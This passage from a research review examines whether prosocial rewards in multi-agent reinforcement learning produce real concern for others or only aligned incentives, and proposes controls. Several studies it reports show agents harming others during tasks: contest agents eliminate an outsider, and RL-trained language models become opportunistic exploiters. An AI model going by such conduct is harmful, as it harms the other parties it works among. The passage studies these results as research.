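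The weight matters more when the Possessor can't see the Partner's energy. At *w* = 0.5, a fed Possessor considering only the next step should pass food if the chance that the Partner is hungry exceeds one in nine, or about 11 per cent. That chance is 10 per cent after one step without food and 19 per cent after two, so the Possessor should pass about every third step. At *w* = 1, any chance of hunger is enough, so the Possessor should pass about every second step. The trained agents in the affective condition did pass food frequently, whether or not the Partner needed it. In the full condition, Possessors passed more selectively when the Partner was hungry. Responding to need, one of the marks of caring discussed earlier, appeared here when the designers gave an agent with the same drive an extra input.

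Yoshida and Man also point out that eating is always best for a Possessor whose reward depends only on its own drive. Seeing the Partner's energy could not change that, so the failure of the cognitive condition follows from the reward. The condition is still a useful control because it rules out the possibility that the extra information alone produced the sharing.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) makes the same separation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents' designers fix a weight of λ on the partner's expected payoff and 1 − λ on the agent's own. Pairs that learned to predict each other but had λ = 0 never cooperated with each other. Pairs with λ = 0.5, which amounts to a team reward, cooperated in 83 per cent of rounds, and pairs with λ = 0.6 in 95 per cent. Cooperation becomes dominant in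 this game when the partner's payoff counts 2/3 as much as the agent's own, which corresponds to λ = 0.4. Mutual cooperation passed 50 per cent in the simulations at about that value.

### When one agent's death ends the game

An episode of the food-sharing task ends for both agents once either has been hungry for ten steps in a row. With many reward functions, this rule would act as a hidden team reward. For example, if the Possessor earned a point for every step on which it was fed, it would stop earning points when the Partner died, so even a selfish Possessor would have good reason to share.

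Yoshida and Man's reward avoids this problem. A Possessor that stays fed has a constant drive, so its reward is zero on every step and it gains nothing from a longer episode. Without discounting, its total reward is its drive at the start minus its drive at the end, multiplied by the constant. The condition without coupling is therefore a fair selfish baseline, but it would not be if someone reused the task with a reward for each step survived.

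The rule also affects the measure of success, which is how long both agents stay alive. The Possessor can always feed itself, so this mainly measures whether it feeds the Partner, which the coupled conditions already reward.

In a third environment, both agents move around a two-dimensional field, and either can have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it. Here a selfish agent has some reason to keep its partner alive, since it may need rescuing itself. But each agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a rescue that far away has almost no value. The agents without coupled drives did not learn to help.

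### Learning to read hunger

In the experiments so far, the simulation supplied the Partner's true energy level, either as something the Possessor could see or as part of its drive. In the later version, the Possessor instead sees the Partner's "expression", five numbers that a fixed, randomly chosen network computes from the Partner's energy. The Possessor knows its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression, which comes from the same network as its own, and uses the estimate in its drive.

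Yoshida and Man tested this in the food-sharing task and in a corridor with five positions, where the Possessor has to fetch food at one end and carry it to the Partner at the other. In the corridor, energy falls by 0.003 per step and a meal adds 0.1. A Partner that starts at the ideal level of 0 and never eats reaches the fatal level of −1 after about 333 steps. The table gives the mean number of steps that both agents survived in the corridor, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over 20 runs:

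| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Possessor sees the expression, drives not coupled | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Drives coupled | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

Without coupling, the agents lasted about as long as an unfed Partner would. With coupling and a trained decoder, they lasted much longer, so the Possessor did not need built-in access to the Partner's energy.

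This improves on rewards computed directly from other agents' payoffs. It also suggests a way around Turner's objection that genes cannot attach a reward to a concept whose location in the brain is unpredictable. The design fixes where the decoder's output is, and learning only makes that output more accurate. An inherited rule could, in principle, connect the output to a drive before the animal has learned to read faces.

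But the Possessor learned only how to detect hunger. Its reward included a weight on that hunger from the beginning, so this is not yet value generation.

The survival times with an untrained decoder surprised Yoshida and Man. They suspect the effect is related to energy being continuous in the corridor, since they didn't see it in the food-sharing task, where energy is either high or low. In some runs, the random decoder's output may have happened to fall when the Partner ate, which would have rewarded the Possessor for feeding it. The wide confidence intervals are consistent with a mixture of successful and failed runs. If this is right, some Possessors kept a Partner alive for a long time even though the signal they learned from was not designed to measure its hunger accurately.

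### Rewarding influence on others

The social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues does not include other agents' payoffs. An agent learns from a weighted sum of its own environment payoff and its influence, which is how much its action changes what the other agents do next. To calculate the influence on one other agent, the program compares the probabilities of that agent's possible actions, given what the first agent has just done, with the average probabilities over all the actions the first agent might have taken instead. The influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart they are.

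Suppose that a second agent heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if the first moves right and 0.1 if it moves left, and that the first agent does each half the time. The average probability is 0.5, so the influence of either move is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the second agent is better off in the orchard. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent may influence another in an uncooperative way.

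They nevertheless found that influence often took the form of useful information. In one recording of Cleanup, an influencing agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so agents that couldn't see the orchard could tell from its movements whether there was anything to eat. In a second experiment, agents could send each other symbols. The receivers chose their movements to increase their own payoffs, so a sender could influence them reliably only if its messages helped them. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

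This is another way to align incentives. The sender's reward has no term for the receiver's good, but because the receiver is self-interested, the sender earns more reward by being helpful. Jaques and colleagues note that this may depend on repeated interaction, because a sender that misleads others would lose its influence over time.

A smaller test shows how easily such behaviour could be mistaken for kindness. One agent is shut in a box, and another can either let it out or go on eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Selfish agents opened the box in 0 per cent of episodes and influence-rewarded agents in 88 per cent, usually within the first few steps. A freed agent can do many things that a trapped one can't, so opening the box brings a burst of influence reward. An obvious control would be to let the same agent do something that changes another agent's behaviour just as much but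 harms that agent.

The main study has good ablations. In each of its three experiments, Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that had the same extra information or network parts but no influence reward, and these agents earned less. The final group scores were:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse (Hughes and colleagues' agents) | 275 | 750 |
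| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by the agent's own model of others | 392 | 588 |

Each kind of influence reward beat the selfish baseline in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The Harvest results exclude runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples. When one agent collects no apples, the others can more easily harvest sustainably, and the group's score goes up.

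In a supplement, Jaques and colleagues describe agents trained on something close to a team reward. Each agent learned from its own payoff plus a weight times the sum of everyone else's. They tried weights between 0 and 2, and 0.85 worked best in both games. These agents earned higher group scores, as expected, but their individual payoffs were very unequal. In Cleanup, whenever the group scored more than 20 points, at least one agent earned nothing. Like the full-time cleaners described earlier, such an agent may still have received plenty of training reward from the others' payoffs.

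The supplement plots these results but leaves them out of its table of final scores, so it's hard to tell whether influence did better than a near-team reward. The two rewards do affect the division of apples differently, since an influencing agent usually still has an incentive to increase its own payoff.

### Letting evolution choose the reward

Hughes and colleagues left open whether inequity aversion could evolve among learning agents. Later in 2018, in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues also added a social term to each agent's payoff, but let evolution set its parameters. The term is the output of a neural network with two hidden units and 14 parameters, which receives the recent rewards of all five players, smoothed over time. Agents learned during each episode with a given network, and over many episodes the program copied the more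 successful networks with small random changes.

Fourteen numbers make a very compact generator, and no designer chose their values, so this comes closer to the compact generator hypothesis than a hand-written reward does. But the results depended heavily on how the experimenters arranged selection:

| Reward network | Choice of players | Selection of reward networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
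| One per agent | Random | By the agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Similar cooperativeness | None | Same as the first row |
| One per agent | Similar cooperativeness | By the agent's own return | Very high in both |
| One shared by the group | Random | By the group's total return | As high as the row above |

In the last row, the experimenters selected reward networks by the same score that measures cooperation, so a network survived only if groups that used it did well. This in effect moved the team reward from learning to evolution. The agents' policies still learned from individual payoffs plus the evolved term, and they were still selected by individual returns.

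The evolved networks support this. Wang and colleagues concluded from the final parameters that in Cleanup it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding, so evolution had again produced the other-regarding weight. In Harvest, the two hidden units had large effects in opposite directions, which they interpret as a more complex reward, perhaps needed to keep agents from taking too many apples.

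The problem also applies to the fourth row, even though neither learning nor selection used a group payoff there, because the program sorted agents by how cooperative they had recently been. In Cleanup it counted the steps they spent cleaning, and in Harvest it favoured those that had earned less than the group's average. Cooperative agents therefore met other cooperative agents and shared in the benefits of their work. The designers' measure of cooperation thus played the role that relatedness plays in Hamilton's rule.

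Wang and colleagues' method is a better model of how an innate drive could arise than a weight that a designer writes into the code. It fits the account in which shared interest shapes a drive over generations and individuals then learn from it. But it explains only where the reward came from. By the time an agent in Cleanup starts to learn, its reward network already gives it credit for apples that other agents collect, and the experiment doesn't test whether learning adds any further concern for others.

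The study also compared networks that use recent rewards with networks that use the agents' predictions of future rewards. The networks that use predictions were generally less successful and less stable. The study did not train agents directly on a team reward. Since the evolved network in Cleanup seems to do little more than put a positive weight on others' rewards, a run with a fixed weight would have shown how much evolution added.

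### What each study compared

Only Wei and colleagues present a team reward as a baseline in their main results. The active-inference model includes one as a point on its scale, and Jaques and colleagues include something close to one in their supplement.

| Study | Others' payoffs in the reward | Comparisons | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Yes, as differences in running scores, with a negative weight on agents that are ahead | Selfish agents; guilt and envy separately; different numbers of averse agents; delayed signal | Team reward |
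| *Social diversity and social preferences* | Yes, as a ratio to the agent's own | Uniform targets of 0°, 45° and 90°; mixed targets | Team reward; a uniform target of 75° |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes, with more weight than the agent's own | Selfish agents; team reward; inequity aversion; different values of both parameters | Repeated runs of the main Harvest comparison |
| Yoshida and Man | Yes, half of the partner's drive | Seeing the partner's state and coupling the drives, separately and together; untrained decoder | Any other positive weight, including a team reward |
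| *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents* | Yes, with a weight fixed by the designers | Weights from 0 to 1; prediction without concern | Any way for agents to acquire the weight themselves |
| Jaques and colleagues | No | Selfish agents; the same networks without influence reward; a near-team reward in the supplement | Final scores for the near-team reward; a chance to influence others by harming them |
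| Wang and colleagues | Yes, with parameters set by evolution | No reward network; individual and shared networks; random and sorted groups; past and predicted rewards | Learning directly from a team reward; a fixed weight on others' payoffs |

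## Baselines and ablations that would separate the explanations

The gaps in these comparisons resemble a problem in economics experiments with people. In a public-goods game, each member of a group divides a sum of money between a private account and a common fund that benefits everyone. Each player earns most by contributing nothing, yet people usually contribute a good deal. They may be generous, or they may not have realised that keeping the money pays better. Because nobody can contribute less than nothing, a purely selfish player who makes a mistake always looks generous.

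In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) tried to separate kindness from confusion. His 120 students played ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round and 60 tokens per player. Each token a player kept earned 1 cent. Each token in the common fund earned half a cent for every member, or 2.5 cents in all. Forty students received these earnings. Another forty faced the same decisions, but Andreoni paid them by the rank of their earnings within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the way to earn most, but the prize money was now fixed, so contributions could no longer make the group richer. The remaining forty saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings, which showed the effect of the ranking information alone.

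| Payment | Tokens contributed | Players contributing anything, average round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44% | 72% |
| Ordinary, with ranks shown | 23% | 57% |
| By rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni attributed contributions under payment by rank to confusion, and the difference between the second and third rows to kindness. The drop between the first two rows could be due to either. By this method, kindness accounts for between 43 and 67 per cent of decisions to contribute. Confusion explained 81 per cent of them in the first round and 14 per cent in the last. The control was imperfect, since one student paid by rank wrote that he had started giving everything away to "give others a chance", and Andreoni counted him as confused.

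### Partners that gain nothing

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had each of 32 students play in a group with three computers instead of other people. The students knew that the computers' contributions did not depend on anything they did. A contribution therefore could not help another player. These students still gave 28.6 per cent of their tokens, compared with 52.8 per cent among 20 students in ordinary groups, so Houser and Kurzban attributed about half of ordinary cooperation to confusion. Over ten rounds, contributions fell from 46 to 14 per cent in the computer groups and from 62 to 51 per cent in the ordinary groups.

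Many public-goods experiments ask players to state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Researchers usually class more than half of the players as conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and take this as a sign that they care about fairness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) questioned this interpretation in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* by having 72 people do the task with computers instead of other people. About the same share still behaved as conditional cooperators, and *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that share as roughly 50 per cent. People who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more, and the usual comprehension questions did not ensure that players understood the game.

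In a larger experiment, 845 people did the task twice, once with humans and once with computers that contributed at random. According to *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 83 per cent contributed something to the computers, and average contributions to computers were 89 per cent as large as those to people. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, the pattern expected from someone who understood the game and cared about fairness.

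Other researchers have disputed this reading. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies maximise individual and group income, and found no significant effect on contributions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave players more training and found that they contributed significantly more with humans than with computers. The mix of behavioural types also differed. The researchers suggest that people who still gave to computers may have been following a social norm.

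Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that much of the confusion had survived the training. In the second of Wang, Li and colleagues' two studies, 74 per cent of players gave a wrong answer to a question from the 2016 experiment, which asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no. Only 4 per cent had been wrong on Wang, Li and colleagues' own question, which told players what the others contributed and asked for the most profitable response. The dispute is therefore partly about what a player has to know to count as understanding the game.

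It is also unclear whether playing against a computer removes the social motive. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* (Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues, 2023), 41 men played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against what they believed were a person, a computer and a roulette wheel. The same program controlled all three. The men cooperated about as often with the computer as with the supposed person, and roughly 40 per cent more often with either than with the roulette wheel. If people treat a computer as a kind of partner, they may give to it out of social habit. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* replies that the same habit could affect how people treat strangers in a laboratory, so results from games with human partners would be no easier to interpret.

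I would expect confusion to matter less with artificial agents, since their designers write the reward and can calculate what it favours.

The human experiments offer a useful model for a control, which is to remove the motive in question, keep everything else the same, and see how much of the behaviour remains. However, an agent that feeds its partner may be following its incentives exactly, unlike people who give to a computer against theirs.

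### Controls for artificial agents

A study of a new prosocial reward could use any of these controls:

| Control | What the experimenters change | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish baseline | Remove the social term | The game or the learning algorithm produces the help unaided |
| Team reward | Set *w* to 1 | Any reward that fully counts the partner's payoff would do as well |
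| Sweep of *w* | Try several fixed weights | The new reward only counts the partner more or less strongly |
| Partner's state visible but unpaid | Add the information and leave out the reward | Extra information produces the help |
| Unrelated agent's payoffs | Take the social reward from a different partner in another run | Any extra reward of that size and frequency would do |
| Exploration bonus | Reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations | The social term only made the agent try more things |
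| Potential-based version | Keep the prompt signal and cancel the incentive | The social term only made a profitable policy easier to find |
| No social term at test, learning frozen | Stop training, then remove the term | The agent needs the reward as a cue |
| No social term at test, learning continued | Remove the term and keep training | The help lasts only while the term pays for it |
| Unfamiliar partners | Pair the agent with partners from other runs | The agents have only adapted to one another's habits |
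| Changed signals of need | Alter how hunger looks | A fixed visual pattern triggers the help |
| Rising cost of help | Make the agent give up more | The agent helps only because it loses little |

The sweep over fixed weights matters because team reward can be an easy baseline to beat. In SocialJax's Clean Up, a new reward could outscore team reward and still do worse than a fixed weight of 0.5.

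Yoshida and Man's observation-only condition is the fourth control. It separated two kinds of information that usually arrive together and showed which one mattered. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) did something similar with 616 people in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, by varying what players saw after each round. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among players who saw only their own earnings than among those who saw only what others had contributed.

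For the unrelated-agent control, which psychologists call a yoked control, experimenters record every social reward in one training run and play the recording back to an agent in another. The second agent receives the same amounts at the same rate, but nothing it does for its own partner affects them. If it helps as much as the original agent, the link to the partner's welfare was unnecessary. If it helps less, the randomness of the rewards may have slowed its learning, so experimenters should check that it still learned to feed itself.

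A common exploration bonus gives the agent a reward proportional to 1/√*n* on its *n*th visit to a situation, so the bonus shrinks as the situation becomes familiar. This would be a good comparison for the influence reward described earlier, because an agent rewarded for novelty might also open the box and free the trapped agent.

Researchers can remove the social term from the reward either after freezing learning or while learning continues. If learning is frozen, the removal cannot affect a policy that doesn't receive the reward as an input, so continued helping confirms only that the code works as intended. If learning continues, the agent can learn that helping no longer increases its reward, and how quickly it stops helping is informative when compared with team-reward agents in the same test.

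Changing the colour that marks a hungry partner from red to blue would confuse a caring agent as much as any other. Experimenters can let the agent see its own new colour when it is hungry and update only the part of the network that reads hunger, keeping the rest frozen. The agent can then recover if it responds to hunger, but not if it follows a routine tied to red.

### Added rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

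An added reward can speed up learning without giving an agent any new reason to help. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when this is guaranteed. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s*. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a run that starts in *s*₀, the discounted extras are

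γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the run continues indefinitely, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and his colleagues also proved that an added reward of any other form changes the best policy in some environments.

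The argument extends to several learners. Each agent's return shifts by a constant whatever the others do, so its best response to them stays the same. But if a game has more than one stable outcome, the added reward can affect which one the agents reach.

The food-sharing task shows how small the difference can be between an incentive and a learning aid. Yoshida and Man's social term, with a weight of 0.5, pays half of any fall in the Partner's drive, which is 3.00 when it is hungry and 0.05 when it is fed. The potential-based counterpart sets Φ to −0.5 times that drive. With γ at 0.99, and leaving out the constant that multiplies both, the payments are:

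| What happens to the Partner | Social term | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, then fed | +1.475 | +1.475 |
| Fed, then hungry | −1.475 | −1.460 |
| Stays hungry | 0 | +0.015 |
| Stays fed | 0 | +0.00025 |

Both versions give a reward of 1.475 when the Possessor feeds a hungry Partner. But the potential-based version also gives 0.015 for every step the Partner stays hungry, which is worth 1.5 over an endless run. Feeding the Partner and keeping it fed is also worth 1.5, so the Possessor gains nothing overall by feeding it, and the best policy is again to eat everything.

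If training produces lasting help with the social term but not with the potential-based version, immediate feedback alone was not enough to produce it. Agents that learn imperfectly may share for a while under either version. The potential-based rewards also fail to cancel out if episodes end early, unless the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In the original task, where starvation ends the episode, that would mean giving the Possessor 1.5 points when the Partner dies.

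Potential-based rewards are most useful as a control in games where helping already increases the helper's own reward, such as the hidden gift task. If a potential-based bonus were enough to make agents pass on the key, a prosocial reward with the same effect would need no further explanation.

### Two contests with unfamiliar partners

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams trained agents for four games, including Clean Up and a prisoner's dilemma. The organisers then placed the agents among background players that the teams had not seen. The submitted agents were the majority in some scenarios and a minority in others, where they joined a group that had its own way of playing. In Clean Up, one of the background players cleaned only when others did.

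In the final round, 23 teams faced 51 new scenarios, with 80 episodes per submission. The organisers ranked the teams by the average return of each team's own agents, and eight teams beat the best existing baseline. The winning entry used hand-written rules, including rules for telling teammates from outsiders, instead of a trained network. Many high-scoring agents left the background players badly off. In one recording, two teammates eliminated the only outsider and then shared its territory.

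A reader who saw only the ranking could take those two for good cooperators. Trivedi and colleagues recommend also measuring how the background players fare, and any test of helpfulness towards strangers would need to do this. We would also expect this result from agents trained on a reward summed over teammates, since that reward gives outsiders no weight. One entry did train its agents this way.

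*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a successor contest for agents that use language models. Its five settings included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and forming an alliance between two villages. All 25 teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the code around it. The design bases an agent's score on how many members of the group play cooperative strategies, so the agent gets credit for drawing others into cooperation.

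The average agent scored 0.426 in the new scenarios, on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the scenarios available during development, so some agents had probably overfitted to those. These results are for a 2024 model and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

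Both contests measured whether cooperative skill carries over to strangers. An agent that had learned when cooperation increases its reward could do very well in either without valuing anyone's welfare. A poor result is also hard to interpret, because an agent might wish strangers well but not know how to work with them.

### A worked design for food sharing

The following design and predictions are original to this reference. The design compares a new prosocial reward with the controls above in an extended version of Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task. Besides incentive alignment and value generation, it tests a third explanation, faster learning, in which helping already increased the helper's own reward and the social term only made helping easier to discover.

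One learner has food, and a scripted Partner needs it. As before, a fed agent becomes hungry with probability 0.1 on each step without a meal. Episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the Partner's death can't end the learner's rewards. Every learner sees its own expression and the Partner's, so the selfish baseline is also an observation-only control.

The experiment needs two versions of the task:

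- In the one-way version, only the learner ever has food. Sharing never benefits a selfish learner, so faster learning cannot explain it.
- In the turn-taking version, the food moves to the other agent every 20 steps. The Partner feeds a hungry learner only if the learner fed it when it was last hungry.

In the turn-taking version, a learner that gets no help spends about 12 of the Partner's 20 steps hungry. Giving away one meal gives it a one-in-ten chance of one extra hungry step. So helping is worthwhile even for a selfish learner, but the benefit can arrive up to 40 steps later, and the learner may have trouble connecting it with the help.

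Nine training conditions run in both versions:

| Condition | Number |
|---|---|
| Selfish baseline | 1 |
| New prosocial reward, scaled so that feeding the Partner earns half as much as feeding itself | 1 |
| Fixed weights of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 | 3 |
| Team reward | 1 |
| Social payments from an unrelated Partner | 1 |
| Exploration bonus with the same total | 1 |
| Potential-based version of the new reward's fixed-weight counterpart | 1 |

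Each condition gets 50 random seeds, which makes 900 training runs. Fifty runs per condition give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 85 per cent in the share of runs in which agents learn to help. Yoshida and Man's 20 runs per condition produced some very wide confidence intervals. A thousand test episodes from one trained network count as one run, because they all depend on what that network happened to learn.

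The main measure is how much more often a fed learner passes food when the Partner is hungry than when the Partner is fed. This distinguishes help that responds to need, one of the marks of caring, from giving regardless of need. The experimenters also record how long each agent goes hungry and how much training the learner needs.

The weights are based on the point at which passing food becomes better than keeping it. In the one-way version, passing a meal to a hungry Partner gives it about 9.2 extra fed steps, after discounting at 0.99, and adds 0.1 hungry steps for the learner. Passing food is better when *w* exceeds 0.1/9.2, or about 0.011, so a learner with a weight of 0.005 should keep the food and one with 0.05 should share it.

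The same calculation predicts exactly how long the food supply can stop before helping is no longer worthwhile. Suppose the supply stops for *k* steps, starting on the step when the learner passes a meal. The learner sees *k* and trains on many values of it. Helping is worthwhile up to *k* = 11 at a weight of 0.5, and up to *k* = 17 under a team reward.

The learners also train alone in episodes with water, where they get thirsty and see how thirst changes their own expression. No Partner is thirsty in training, and no reward depends on a Partner's thirst. After training, with learning frozen, each learner has water and meets a thirsty Partner for the first time. In some test episodes, the Partner instead shows an unfamiliar expression unrelated to need.

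| Test | Incentive alignment | Faster learning | Value generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way version, new reward | Learner shares | Learner doesn't share | Learner shares |
| Turn-taking version, potential-based reward | Learns no sooner than the selfish baseline | Learns about as soon as with the full social term | No clear prediction |
| Rising cost, one-way version | Help stops near the cost that the weight predicts | No help at any cost | Help may continue beyond that cost |
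| Thirsty Partner | Passes water no more selectively than learners with unrelated payments | Same as incentive alignment | Passes water mainly when the Partner is thirsty |

The table omits a test with unfamiliar Partners who have familiar expressions, because a learner that reads hunger would feed them under every explanation that predicts sharing. The test is still worth running, since a failure would show that the help depended on one Partner's habits.

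The thirst test best separates value generation from its rivals. If selective water-sharing had a 40 per cent chance under value generation and a 5 per cent chance under incentive alignment (again, invented numbers), observing it would raise the odds of value generation from 1:4 to 2:1, which a high cooperation score could not do. A learner might pass by following a general rule of relieving any expression that resembles its own when it is in need. That would go beyond what its reward specified, but it would not prove that the learner valued the Partner's welfare for its own sake. A learner that fails may not recognise thirst in another agent, so the experimenters should check whether its network can distinguish a thirsty Partner from one that isn't.

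Researchers should also run the thirst test on the team-reward agents. If those agents share water as selectively as the agents with the new reward, the behavior would still be interesting, but it couldn't be attributed specifically to the new reward.

A group that can run only three controls should choose team reward, social rewards from an unrelated agent, and a need that the reward never covered. Team reward shows whether the new term adds anything to ordinary shared incentives. The unrelated rewards rule out the effects of extra reward, and they can largely replace the selfish baseline because agents that receive them also gain nothing by helping. Only the uncovered need tests whether a learned concern affects behavior where the reward offers no incentive. Potential-based shaping can wait if the experimenters use the one-way version, where a short calculation already rules out faster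 learning as the reason for sharing.

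## Whether helpfulness outlasts the shared reward

An agent that helps a partner because its reward includes the partner's payoff may keep helping after the designer removes that payoff from the reward. Removing it only at test is a weak check, because a frozen policy cannot detect the change. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) avoided this problem by giving agents information about how much of one another's payoff their reward included, and by varying that amount between episodes. At test, Baker could then tell the agents that their reward included none of one another's payoff.

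### Training with changing stakes

At the start of each training episode, Baker's program divides the agents at random into groups, some of which may have only one member. An agent's reward is a weighted average of the payoffs in its group, including its own, with weights drawn at random, and the payoffs of agents outside the group don't affect it. Each agent sees these weights with random noise added, and also sees how strong its own noise is. Since the noise differs between agents, one of two partners may know that they are partners while the other has little idea. Baker expected an agent that can't tell who its partners are to learn to judge others by what they do.

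The main test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner loses 2. Cooperating always lowers an agent's own score by 2 points and raises its partner's by 4, so in a single round it is worthwhile when the other-regarding weight *w* exceeds 1/2. Half the two-agent training episodes put the agents in separate groups, where *w* is 0. When they are in the same group, the random weights give a *w* above 1/2 three times out of four. So for any one agent, cooperating was the better single-round move in about three-eighths of the two-agent training episodes.

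At test, *w* was 0 and the agents saw this without noise. Agents trained only on their own payoffs defected against each other, as usual. Baker's agents cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

A selfish agent can earn more points by reciprocating in this game, so what looks like helpfulness that outlasted the stake may be self-interested. If the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, and each round is followed by another with probability 0.9, as in training, an agent that always cooperates can expect 20 points, compared with 4 for one that always defects. Baker's agents may therefore have found a high-scoring arrangement that selfish learners tend to miss. In that case, the changing stakes would have helped them learn to cooperate, and their cooperation at test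 would not require any remaining concern for the partner.

One ablation does suggest that agents kept cooperating out of habit after it stopped earning them reward. Baker gave both agents the same noise level but let each see its own noisy version of the weights. These agents learned to cooperate, but they often did so even with the program that always defected, losing 2 points each time and getting nothing back. When both agents instead saw exactly the same noisy weights, they ended up defecting.

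Baker also tried weights that made group members share rewards almost equally, so that each episode had either nearly a team reward or no sharing. Without noise, reciprocity never emerged, presumably because agents that always know which kind of episode they are in can learn a separate policy for each and don't need to watch what their partner does.

In a three-player version, an agent sat out until the last round and then met a program it had only observed playing others. The agent defected more often if that program had been defecting. Neither selfish agents nor agents trained without noise learned to do this.

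The agents' cooperation could also exclude others. In *Oasis*, a simulated physical world with enough food for two of three agents, agents trained with high uncertainty tended to form an alliance of two. The third agent then accounted for up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode.

In Cleanup and Harvest, Baker's agents reached collective returns comparable to those of earlier methods, while selfish agents did not. Noise made no difference in these games, and random weights that the agents could see clearly were enough, so reciprocity is a less certain explanation than in the prisoner's dilemma, where it depended on noise. Unfamiliarity with selfish play is also an unlikely explanation, because if there were five agents, as in Hughes and colleagues' versions, each would have been alone in its group in about a third of training episodes and would have earned less in those episodes by cleaning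 without reward. The agents may have learned to clean as long as others did, or they may have responded only weakly to the information about their stakes. Placing them with partners that never clean would help distinguish these two explanations, but Baker reports only the collective return for both games.

### Language models trained on a group's reward

Language models learn much about cooperation from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can weaken a cooperative habit as well as create one. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with cooperative tendencies became opportunistic after standard multi-agent reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, and could then exploit even advanced models. Models trained with a different algorithm, which accounts for how the other player learns, achieved higher collective payoffs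 and still resisted exploitation.

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compares team and individual reward directly. Four copies of a small language model each received a private number, and at least one of them had to submit the full sorted list. Groups trained on a team reward succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when each agent earned reward only for its own correct list. Sharing a number helps only the other agents. Over training, more and more of the individually rewarded agents read their messages before sending anything, and many eventually sent nothing.

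In a second task, where the agents searched a branching maze for an exit, individual reward worked about as well as team reward. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the agents having no conflict of interest, since any agent can reach the exit and use the others' reports to do so. The agents also started this task with demonstrations of useful messages, which they did not have in the number task. Part of the difference between the tasks may therefore be that the demonstrations taught the agents to report, and individual reward never discouraged reporting enough to make them stop.

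The team-trained groups kept their advantage in the number task with up to twelve agents, so their skill carried over to larger groups. However, their reward had covered this task. Some work on moral rewards has a similar limit. *MoralReason* (2025) notes that language models that Tennant and colleagues trained to follow moral principles in games also followed them in similar games, but argues that this similarity makes it hard to establish that the models learned morality more generally.

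Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, tested a model further from its training tasks. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others. Every copy learned from the same collective result, across 147 environments that included research and software work. They then had versions of the model from different stages of training play collective-action games.

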